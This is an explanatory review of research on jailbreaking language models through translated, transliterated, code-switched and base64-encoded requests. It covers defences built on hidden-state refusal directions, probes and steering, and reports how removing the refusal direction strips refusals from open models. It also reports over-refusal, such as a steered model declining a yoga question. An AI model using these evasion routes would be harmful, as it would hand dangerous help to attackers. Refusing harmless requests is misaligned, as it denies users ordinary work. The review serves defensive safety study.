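# Defending language models against multilingual and encoded jailbreaks by acting on their hidden states

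## How do translated and encoded requests get past safety training?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained in stages. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. This gives it knowledge of grammar, facts and programming, and a working command of many languages. Its developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, such as a request for bomb-making steps. The part that teaches refusal is called safety training, and most of its examples are in English.

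A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks are long prompts full of role play and invented rules, but some take almost no effort. An attacker can use an online translator to put a request into Zulu, or send an encoded input, which is the request rewritten by a fixed rule such as swapping each letter for another. The model often understands the text and answers, although it would have refused the English original.

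Some researchers try to defend against translated and encoded jailbreaks by reading or changing a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They hope these numbers depend more on a request's meaning than on its language. A simpler alternative is to convert every request into English and run a filter on it.

### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns some abilities without learning to refuse harmful requests that use them. It then follows those requests as it would any other instruction.

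Wei and colleagues' clearest example is base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain text, which turns every three bytes into four characters. Large models learn base64 during pretraining, but safety training is unlikely to include examples written in it. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the models they tested, so this is an inference from the models' behaviour, which is consistent with it. They took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. When they sent the prompts in plain English, GPT-4 answered one and Claude v1.3 answered none. When they sent them in base64 and asked for a base64 reply, GPT-4 answered 11 and Claude answered 12. Encoding only the request or only the reply worked less often.

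Of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's 32 replies to base64 prompts, one was a harmful answer and two were refusals. The other 29 were neither, because the model could not read the encoding. The attack fails when a model cannot read the input, so the danger should be greatest when a model can read an input well but its safety training does not cover it. As models improve, they learn to read more encodings, and each one may open a new gap in that coverage.

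A filter that cannot decode base64 cannot recognize a harmful request encoded in it, and Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Translated requests work for the same reason, and two papers later in 2023 measured how often they succeed. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages to make the MultiJail dataset. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the prompts in English, but in Bengali the rates were 28.25% for ChatGPT and 12.7% for GPT-4. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of them in Zulu, and to 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages.

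A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data. Since developers rarely publish that data, researchers estimate each language's share from the web. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The labels vary between papers, and Yong and colleagues classify Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues classify it as low-resource.

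GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong prompts, far fewer than in Zulu, yet it also gave fewer harmful answers because two-thirds of its replies were either nonsense or a translation of the question. GPT-3.5 had failed in the same way on base64 prompts. By the time of the GPT-4 tests, base64 worked on only one of the 520 prompts. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against known attacks. If so, that protection did not extend to Zulu.

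### The gap in 2026

Those models are long obsolete, and results since then have been more mixed. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran the widest recent test in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They built MSAFETEMP, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts whose evaluation set covers 60 languages. Because a well-behaved model will often refuse even to translate a harmful prompt, they had a model replace the words that made each prompt harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. The model translated this template and then filled the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with innocent words produced a harmless version of each prompt for measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

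The table shows results for six of the open models tested on 200 harmful requests. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.

| Model | Attack success, English original (%) | Attack success, translated (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
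| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

A model's safety score in English is a poor guide to its score in other languages. Olmo had a perfect score in English, but about one in seven of its answers was harmful after translation. Llama did worse in English than after translation. Qwen3.5 almost never failed in either case. GPT-OSS resisted attacks equally well but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. The direction of the gap can also change with the prompts, since Gemma did better after translation on this set but worse on a second set of 500 (0.8% in English, 3.2% translated).

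Another language model judged all these answers. Human raters who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so the over-refusal column probably overstates how often models refuse harmless requests.

The safety gap between low- and high-resource languages has largely disappeared in the strongest closed models, at least for single questions in a chat. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 newer models and found unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no gap. The gap was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages, gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus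 4.8 perfect scores both in English and overall. Models without perfect scores average 0.03 lower overall than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Translated requests appear to get past safety training more often when models use tools than when they only chat. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages, then sent harmful requests that each included a link to a useful page. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 21.3% in English to 77.4% in Igbo. In four closed models, fetching for harmful requests rose from 39.1%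 in English to 73.3% in Igbo but stayed near 95% for harmless ones, so the models were not simply using the tool more overall. Those closed models also gave harmful answers more often once they had the page. None of the four is among the models with a perfect score on AIR-BENCH Live, so these findings do not conflict with the benchmark results, but good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agents.

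Nawal and colleagues also audited answers that a judge had marked as not harmful. For four small open models told to reply in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of these answers were real refusals. Another 51.5% were complaints about the language or replies too confused to be useful. A low attack success rate in a language the model handles badly may therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the vulnerability will get worse as the model gets better at the language.

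### What happens when the safety data are only in English

This evidence is consistent with mismatched generalisation, but it does not show that English-heavy safety training causes the gap, because most of these models' safety data are secret. A better test would take a model that does not refuse and train it to refuse using a known mix of languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did roughly that with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer.

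One study started with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had modified to remove refusals. The modified 70B model answered 68% of the harmful test prompts. The study then trained each model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation. After training on English alone, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of English prompts, but to an average of 9.06% in the six languages the study classes as low-resource, and to 19.8% in Slovenian. After training on all 12 languages, the low-resource average was 0.77%.

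The comparison is flawed because the English-only set held 2,889 examples and the balanced one 34,668, giving the second model twelve times as many examples from which to learn to refuse. After training on 17,334 examples in the six high-resource languages, the 70B model still failed on 11.1% of Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.5% after balanced training. Volume alone seems unlikely to explain that difference, though a run with sets of equal size would have settled the question.

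The 8B model fits this explanation less well. English-only training left it with a lower attack success rate in the low-resource languages than balanced training did, 3.29% against 5.98%. But it also answered in the language of the question much less often, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Presumably it was switching to English, where it had learned to refuse. These figures count a refusal in English as safe, even when the question was in another language.

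Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models, using prompts in 44 languages. The attack success rate of Olmo-3-7B on their 200 requests fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8% and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 76.2%. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training set as in those included. Some of what the model learns about refusing must therefore be common to many languages, contrary to the strictest reading of mismatched generalisation, under which refusal would not extend beyond the training languages. The natural place to look for this shared learning is in the model's hidden states.

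### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every list, based partly on the lists of earlier tokens and partly on the list itself. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, which papers also call an activation or a representation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The hidden state at the end of a prompt must therefore contain the information that determines whether the reply opens with "Sure" or "I'm sorry".

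A list of numbers is also a point in space, and that makes simple geometry possible. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models and recorded the hidden states at the tokens just after the instruction. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

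r = (harmful mean) − (harmless mean)

This is the difference in means. Dividing r by its own length gives v, an arrow of length 1 that points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. For any hidden state h, three calculations then matter:

- The score of a prompt along the direction is vᵀh: multiply the matching entries of v and h, and add up the results.
- Addition replaces h with h + λv, where λ sets the size of the push.
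- Removal replaces h with h − vvᵀh, which takes out the part of h that lies along v and leaves everything else alone.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (6,2) and harmless prompts average (2,2). Dividing their difference, (4,0), by its length, 4, gives v = (1,0). A new prompt at (5,3) scores 5 along v, closer to the harmful average of 6 than to the harmless average of 2. Removing the v component subtracts 5 from the first number and gives (0,3). Adding v to the original state with λ = 3 gives (8,3). The second number, which could hold the topic or the language, stays at 3 in both cases.

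The example also shows a weakness in each operation. Pushing a harmless prompt at (2,3) by the same 3 moves it to (5,3), where the suspicious prompt began, so pushing every prompt risks over-refusal. Removal brings the score to 0, whereas harmless prompts in the example score 2. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general point that removal isn't guaranteed to produce a meaningful hidden state, and reports that it produced nonsense in one model.

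In most chat models, a single direction in the hidden states can be used to control refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. When they removed it at every layer and token, the models began to comply with harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Anyone with a model's weights can edit them to make the removal permanent, which is how developers strip refusals from models like those in the RefusEU experiments.

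The calculation alone finds only a harmfulness direction, the line along which harmful and harmless prompts differ on average. It is called a refusal direction if adding it makes the model refuse and removing it stops the refusals. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction fully explains refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two operations, with a strength factor on the addition, but treats them as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that it causes refusal. The method needs little change for other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) applies it to each language separately, choosing the direction whose removal most reduces the words that typically open a refusal in that language.

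Defenders can use the same tools. Steering adds a refusal direction to the hidden states while the model runs. It is based on the theory in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) that the model still detects harm in a low-resource language but fails to act on it. Training instead changes the weights so that the model refuses a harmful request the same way in every language. A probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden states and flags a request as harmful, in the simplest case when its score passes a threshold, though ciphers may disturb those states. Translate-then-filter leaves the model unchanged and translates the request into English, or decodes it, before a separate guard model labels it safe or unsafe. Some guards skip the translation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) lists one that covers 17 languages and another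 that covers 119, both relying heavily on machine-translated English safety data.

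## Does the model still recognise harm in a low-resource language?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to represent the request as harmful, perhaps because it understands Swahili badly, or it may have represented the harm and still not refused. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but the two faults need different repairs. If the hidden states carry a signal of harm, a defender can try to strengthen it while the model runs. Otherwise, the model needs more training in Swahili.

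Take again a hidden state with only two numbers, in which English harmful prompts average 6 along the harmfulness direction and harmless ones average 2. Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4, and that Swahili prompts average 3.5 when harmful and 1 when harmless. If the prompts stay close to their averages, every Swahili score is below 4 and the model never refuses in Swahili. But a threshold of 2.25 would still separate the two groups. Adding 1 to every Swahili score would also work, since the harmful prompts would then average 4.5 and the harmless ones only 2. If both Swahili groups averaged 2 instead, no threshold would separate them, and adding enough to make the model refuse the harmful prompts would make it refuse the harmless ones too.

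Xinpeng Wang and colleagues argued in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto answered in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the separation mostly survives and that the models fail to act on it. The two papers disagree even though they tested the same three models on many of the same prompts.

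### Measuring the separation

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a dataset of English prompts and their Google translations into 13 other languages. The harmful prompts come from three collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the answers back into English, and used a guard model, WildGuard, to judge whether the model had complied. The models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the prompts in English and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba, the only low-resource language in the set.

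The refusal direction, which points from harmless to harmful prompts in the hidden states, was nearly parallel across languages such as English, German and Thai, so removing the English direction also weakens refusal in the other languages. In plots of the hidden states, harmful and harmless English prompts formed two distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters were not clearly separated, and the harmful prompts that the models had answered lay in the area between them.

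To put a number on this, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group, and b its average distance from the prompts in the other group. Its score is then:

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The average over all prompts is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. A negative average means that prompts tend to be closer to the other group than to their own. The table lists these scores alongside the compliance rates for six of the languages.

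| Language | Llama: complied (%) | Llama: silhouette | Qwen: complied (%) | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma: complied (%) | Gemma: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 0.25 | 23.4 | 0.22 | 7.9 | 0.29 |
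| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

English has the best-separated groups in every model, as Wang and colleagues' explanation requires, but the other languages fit that explanation poorly. German has the lowest score of the six languages in Llama, yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of the German prompts. Yoruba is by far the least safe language, but it has the second-highest score in both Llama and Qwen and comes last only in Gemma.

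Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to how tightly packed the harmful Yoruba prompts are. Tight packing raises the score even when the other group is close by. If the average distance from a prompt to the rest of its own group is 6 and to the other group is 8, the score is 0.25. If those distances shrink to 2 and 3, the score rises to 0.33 even though the groups are closer together.

The silhouette score has another weakness, which matters more here. It uses every number in the hidden state, including those unrelated to harm. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for harm and the second for topic. Two harmful prompts are at (6,0) and (6,10), and two harmless ones are at (2,0) and (2,10). The first number separates the groups perfectly, but each prompt is 10 away from the other prompt in its group and only 7.4, on average, from the two in the other group, so the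 silhouette score is −0.26. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, many of which could lower the score in this way. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues used the AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher along one direction than a random harmless one. It avoids the problem because it depends only on these scores. In the Swahili example, the AUROC would be 1 even though the model refuses nothing.

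An extended version of PolyRefuse covers 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma's rate fell least, from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. Refusal of harmless prompts rose from about 1% to 9.8%, so the models had not simply stopped refusing. In the worst cases, they refused harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% and 39.8% respectively in Yoruba.

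For the internal measurement, Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages pooled together. They used the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most, a middle layer in Qwen and Gemma and a slightly earlier one in Llama. They then scored the prompts in all 23 languages along this direction. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 even in the worst, including in many cases where the model seldom refused. However, in all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than harmful prompts in high-resource ones, as in the Swahili example.

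At an AUROC of 0.85, the harmless prompt still outscores the harmful one in 15% of random pairs. Aziz and colleagues say only that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures, and allow that some languages may need better representations.

They also found that the balance between the two faults differs from model to model. In a later experiment, they trained a probe and added the direction to every prompt it flagged as harmful. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the probe had missed 93.7%. Of those that Qwen still answered, the probe had flagged 67.8%, but adding the direction had not made Qwen refuse them. This failure was most extreme in Amharic, where the probe flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts and Qwen still answered most of those.

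The two papers report different failure rates for the models. For the Yoruba prompts, Wang and colleagues report that Qwen complied with 74.0% and Gemma with 56.6%. Aziz and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, and their figures imply 56.5% and 33.4%. When Aziz and colleagues checked 600 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they disagreed with 45. In 32 of those, the judge had counted an answer as a refusal, so their refusal rates are probably somewhat too high. The AUROCs are unaffected because they depend on the dataset's own labels.

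### Harm and refusal at different points in the prompt

The software around a chat model adds a few special tokens after the user's words to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that reading the hidden state before these tokens gives very different results from reading it after them.

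The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, and focused on prompts that the models had wrongly answered or refused. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states of harmful prompts that a model had answered mostly clustered with those of other harmful prompts. At the last of the tokens added after the instruction, they clustered with those of harmless prompts that the model had answered. Harmless prompts that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the second mainly whether the model is about to refuse it. The added tokens also help to produce the refusal. Without them, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests instead of 96%.

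Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). But adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not evidence that the two did different things.

The team therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the normal answer is "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction tended to change this answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now took the request to be harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests,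 subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

Some jailbreaks showed the same separation. Optimised nonsense strings and elaborate role-play templates lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well. After training on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness signal barely changed.

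All of this was in English, so it shows that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but not whether this happens in Yoruba. It also affects how to interpret the multilingual studies, because most of them take their measurements at the end of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their analysis "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm. The blurred clusters they found outside English could reflect a weaker tendency to refuse as easily as a poor understanding of the request. The same point strengthens the result from Aziz and colleagues, who still found information about harm where a model that is not going to refuse might be expected to have lost it.

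### Harder comparisons and other attacks

The AUROCs from PolyRefuse may overstate how well the models recognise harm. Most of its harmful prompts are requests for help with wrongdoing, while its harmless ones are everyday requests on quite different subjects. A direction could therefore separate the two groups by topic or style rather than by harm.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used a stricter comparison. They took 385 harmful prompts and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless version of each with the same structure and length. For example, the harmless version of a request for a letter inciting violence against a group is a request for a letter encouraging peace. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained a probe for each language on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use.

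From English down to Hindi and Swahili, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts, and Aya 95%. Aziz and colleagues describe the same pattern, and here topic and style can't easily explain it. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the AUROC fell to nearly 0.5 in the late layers of all three models. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) likewise reports that the signal degrades in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones.

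The Yoruba result has another possible explanation. Ifebi and colleagues read the hidden state of the last token before the reply, which by the late layers is coming to represent the reply's first word. Llama refused none of their translated Yoruba prompts. If it was about to answer every request normally, harmful or not, the late hidden states would look alike even if earlier layers had distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues measured nearer the middle of the network, where accuracy on Yoruba was still well above chance.

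The harm signal is more clearly missing in Guaraní, an indigenous language of South America. Ifebi and colleagues kept only the harm-related part of each hidden state before computing silhouette scores, which mostly prevents irrelevant numbers from distorting them. The Guaraní scores were still close to zero or negative at every layer of every model.

They also compared the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified. If refusal followed recognition, languages with a stronger harm signal at the end of the instruction should have a stronger refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Across languages, the two signals were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53) but strongly negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79).

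Translation was only one of the four attacks in *Minionese*, and the others worked best in different languages:

- **Code-switching** leaves the prompt in English except for the words that make it harmful. It was the least dependent on resource level, with attack success rates on Llama of 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu.
- **Transliteration** writes the translated prompt in another script, such as Korean in Latin letters. Llama failed to refuse 99% of these prompts in Korean and 97% in Chinese, although it is fairly safe in both languages when they are written normally. In several languages that already use the Latin alphabet, the rate was close to zero.
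- **Translationese** sends the prompt into the target language, back into English and out again. On Llama this raised the success rate in Hindi from 15% to 48%.

Ifebi and colleagues suggest that transliteration destroys the harm signal, while translation into languages such as Hindi leaves it too weak to trigger refusal. They think code-switching disturbs how the model identifies the language. The results for translation support their explanation, but their explanations of the other attacks are more speculative because the reported probe results come from translated prompts. The success rates also count any answer that is not a refusal, so some of these attacks may have produced nothing useful. Even so, the Korean figures show that a language can be safe in one script and highly vulnerable in another, which resource level alone does not explain.

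### Do all languages share one direction?

Aziz and colleagues scored every language along a direction taken from high-resource languages. This works only if the model represents harm along roughly the same direction in every language. Wang and colleagues found that it did, but three later studies found much less agreement between languages.

Ifebi and colleagues compared the directions their probes had learned. The angle between the English direction and those for other high-resource languages was 40 to 65 degrees. For the lowest-resource languages it was 85 to 90 degrees, which means the directions were almost unrelated. Part of this gap probably comes from the method. Each probe was trained on only 770 prompts, with several thousand numbers per prompt, so many different directions could separate the two groups, and two probes could learn different ones by chance. A difference in means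 is less sensitive to this chance variation.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did use differences in means and still found little overlap. They also tested the objection that translated English prompts, which most of this research relies on, are not what a speaker of Hausa or Twi would write. They machine-translated Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a chatbot ought to decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each prompt with local phrasing and references.

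The team measured how much of the English refusal direction survives in each language. If r is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, and t is the same difference in the other language, then:

retained share = (rᵀt / rᵀr) × 100%

In the two-number example, the English averages differ by 4 and the Swahili averages by 2.5, so Swahili retains 62.5% of the English difference. Real models retained far less. In each cell, the first value is for the corrected translation and the second is for the culturally adapted version.

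| Model | Twi (%) | Hausa (%) | Amharic (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.8 / 4.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | −7.4 / −7.6 | 27.3 / 27.7 |
| Mistral | 3.7 / 2.4 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 / 6.6 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0.5 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Cultural adaptation made a difference of at most about three percentage points. The literal translations had already lost nearly all of the English signal, except for Swahili in Llama. Oppong and colleagues note that the evidence is correlational, and that the models split Amharic script into so many small tokens that the measurements may be distorted.

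A low retained share is compatible with a high AUROC, because harmful prompts can score only slightly above harmless ones but do so consistently. But a negative share, as found for Amharic in Llama, means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, which makes an AUROC far above 0.5 very unlikely. Aziz and colleagues also tested Amharic in Llama and found that harmful prompts scored higher, so the two studies must differ in more than their choice of measure.

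The prompts are the most likely cause. Aziz and colleagues also tested their probes on IndoSafety, a benchmark in two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages that includes locally written prompts on topics such as religious sensitivities and separatism. The models refused only 6% to 16% of the harmful prompts, but the probes missed only about 5% of them, and even fewer on region-specific topics. Local content therefore did not prevent recognition of harm. The probes did worst on privacy leaks, misinformation and overreliance on chatbots, where the wording is less obviously dangerous than in a request about weapons. Such questions are common in Do-Not-Answer but rare in PolyRefuse. The IndoSafety result is also limited because its harmless prompts came from PolyRefuse and were again easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

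Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer in each of eight languages, and the five that best identified the language. They then measured how similar the directions in the two sets were.

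In the late layers, harm features and language features overlapped noticeably in Llama and Qwen, with average cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.34, but were nearly separate in Gemma. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the harm features for Hindi prompts, all three models gave fewer harmful answers, but the overlap meant that Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi. In Qwen, replacing the harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese made the model stop answering in Vietnamese. A defence that edits safety features one language at a time could therefore make at least some models less able to reply in that language.

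English safety features had the least in common with those of the other languages, which seems to conflict with the near-parallel directions in PolyRefuse. Both findings can be true, because five features are a small part of a hidden state, and an average over many prompts can point the same way in two languages even if the top few features differ. The study is also only indirect evidence on whether models recognise harm, because its features predict whether the answer will be harmful, which also depends on whether the model refuses. None of its eight languages is low-resource.

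### Why the studies disagree

The original dispute arose mostly because the two teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly prompts cluster across the whole hidden state, while Aziz and colleagues measured whether one direction ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The same prompts can easily cluster poorly and still be ranked well. A defence needs only the ranking, so Aziz and colleagues have the stronger argument for the models and prompts that both teams used.

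Existing measurements do not settle whether models recognise harm in the harder cases, Yoruba and Amharic. The Yoruba results depend on which layer the researchers read and how closely the harmless prompts match the harmful ones, and the Amharic results probably depend on how blatant the harmful prompts are. No study has varied these factors one at a time. In a convincing test, native speakers would write matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and researchers would read the hidden states at every layer, at the end of the instruction and at the end of the whole prompt.

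Bad translation complicates the question further, because a garbled request would both look less harmful and draw fewer refusals. Both teams checked for this by translating the prompts back into English and scoring their similarity to the originals. For the harmful Yoruba prompts, Wang and colleagues got 72 out of 100 and Aziz and colleagues got 92, though Aziz and colleagues say they reused Wang and colleagues' translations. The score evidently depends a good deal on the tools used, and neither result shows whether a Yoruba speaker would find the prompts natural.

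Nearly all these experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. Outsiders cannot inspect the hidden states of the strongest closed models to find out why their gap in chat has nearly closed.

For models like the ones tested, the best fix probably depends on the language. In Swahili and Hindi, the signal of harm is usually present but too weak to trigger a refusal, so strengthening it is a reasonable first step. In Guaraní, there may be almost no signal to strengthen, so training looks more promising. Yoruba could fit either case.

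## Does adding an English refusal direction produce refusals in other languages?

If a model detects the harm in a Swahili request too weakly to refuse it, the simplest fix is unconditional steering, which pushes the hidden states of every prompt, harmful or not, towards refusal. Researchers can compute the direction from English prompts alone, and they don't need to retrain the model. This steering nearly eliminates harmful answers in languages where the model is already fairly safe, but often works only partly in the least safe languages. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

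### Computing and adding the vector

Wang and colleagues follow a standard procedure in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. It relies on a refusal score. If p is the total probability that the reply opens with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", then:

refusal score = log(p) − log(1 − p)

The score is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. The procedure has four steps:

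1. Collect 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, leaving out harmful prompts with a negative refusal score.
2. Compute the difference in means at every layer, for each of the special tokens that follow the user's words. Each one is a candidate vector.
3. Remove each candidate from the model in turn, and keep the one whose removal lowers the refusal score most on a separate set of prompts. Reject any candidate that changes the probabilities of the reply's first token too much.
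4. Multiply the chosen vector by a strength between 0 and 1, and add it to the hidden state of every token at that one layer.

If the vector keeps its original length, a strength of 1 moves the average harmless prompt to where the average harmful prompt was.

The best layer depends on the model. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both teams chose the layer by testing what happened when they removed the refusal direction, but a defence has to add it, and the best layer for removing the direction may not be the best for adding it.

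### Results on PolyRefuse

Removing a refusal direction also tests causally whether languages share it. When Wang and colleagues removed the English vector, models began to answer harmful prompts in all the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai vector had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90%. Refusals in these languages therefore depend on a shared direction.

For the defensive test, the team added refusal vectors from English, German and Thai to the same three models. Compliance with harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where the English vector reduced Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. The other languages were an easier test because Gemma had answered fewer than 8% of harmful prompts in each before steering.

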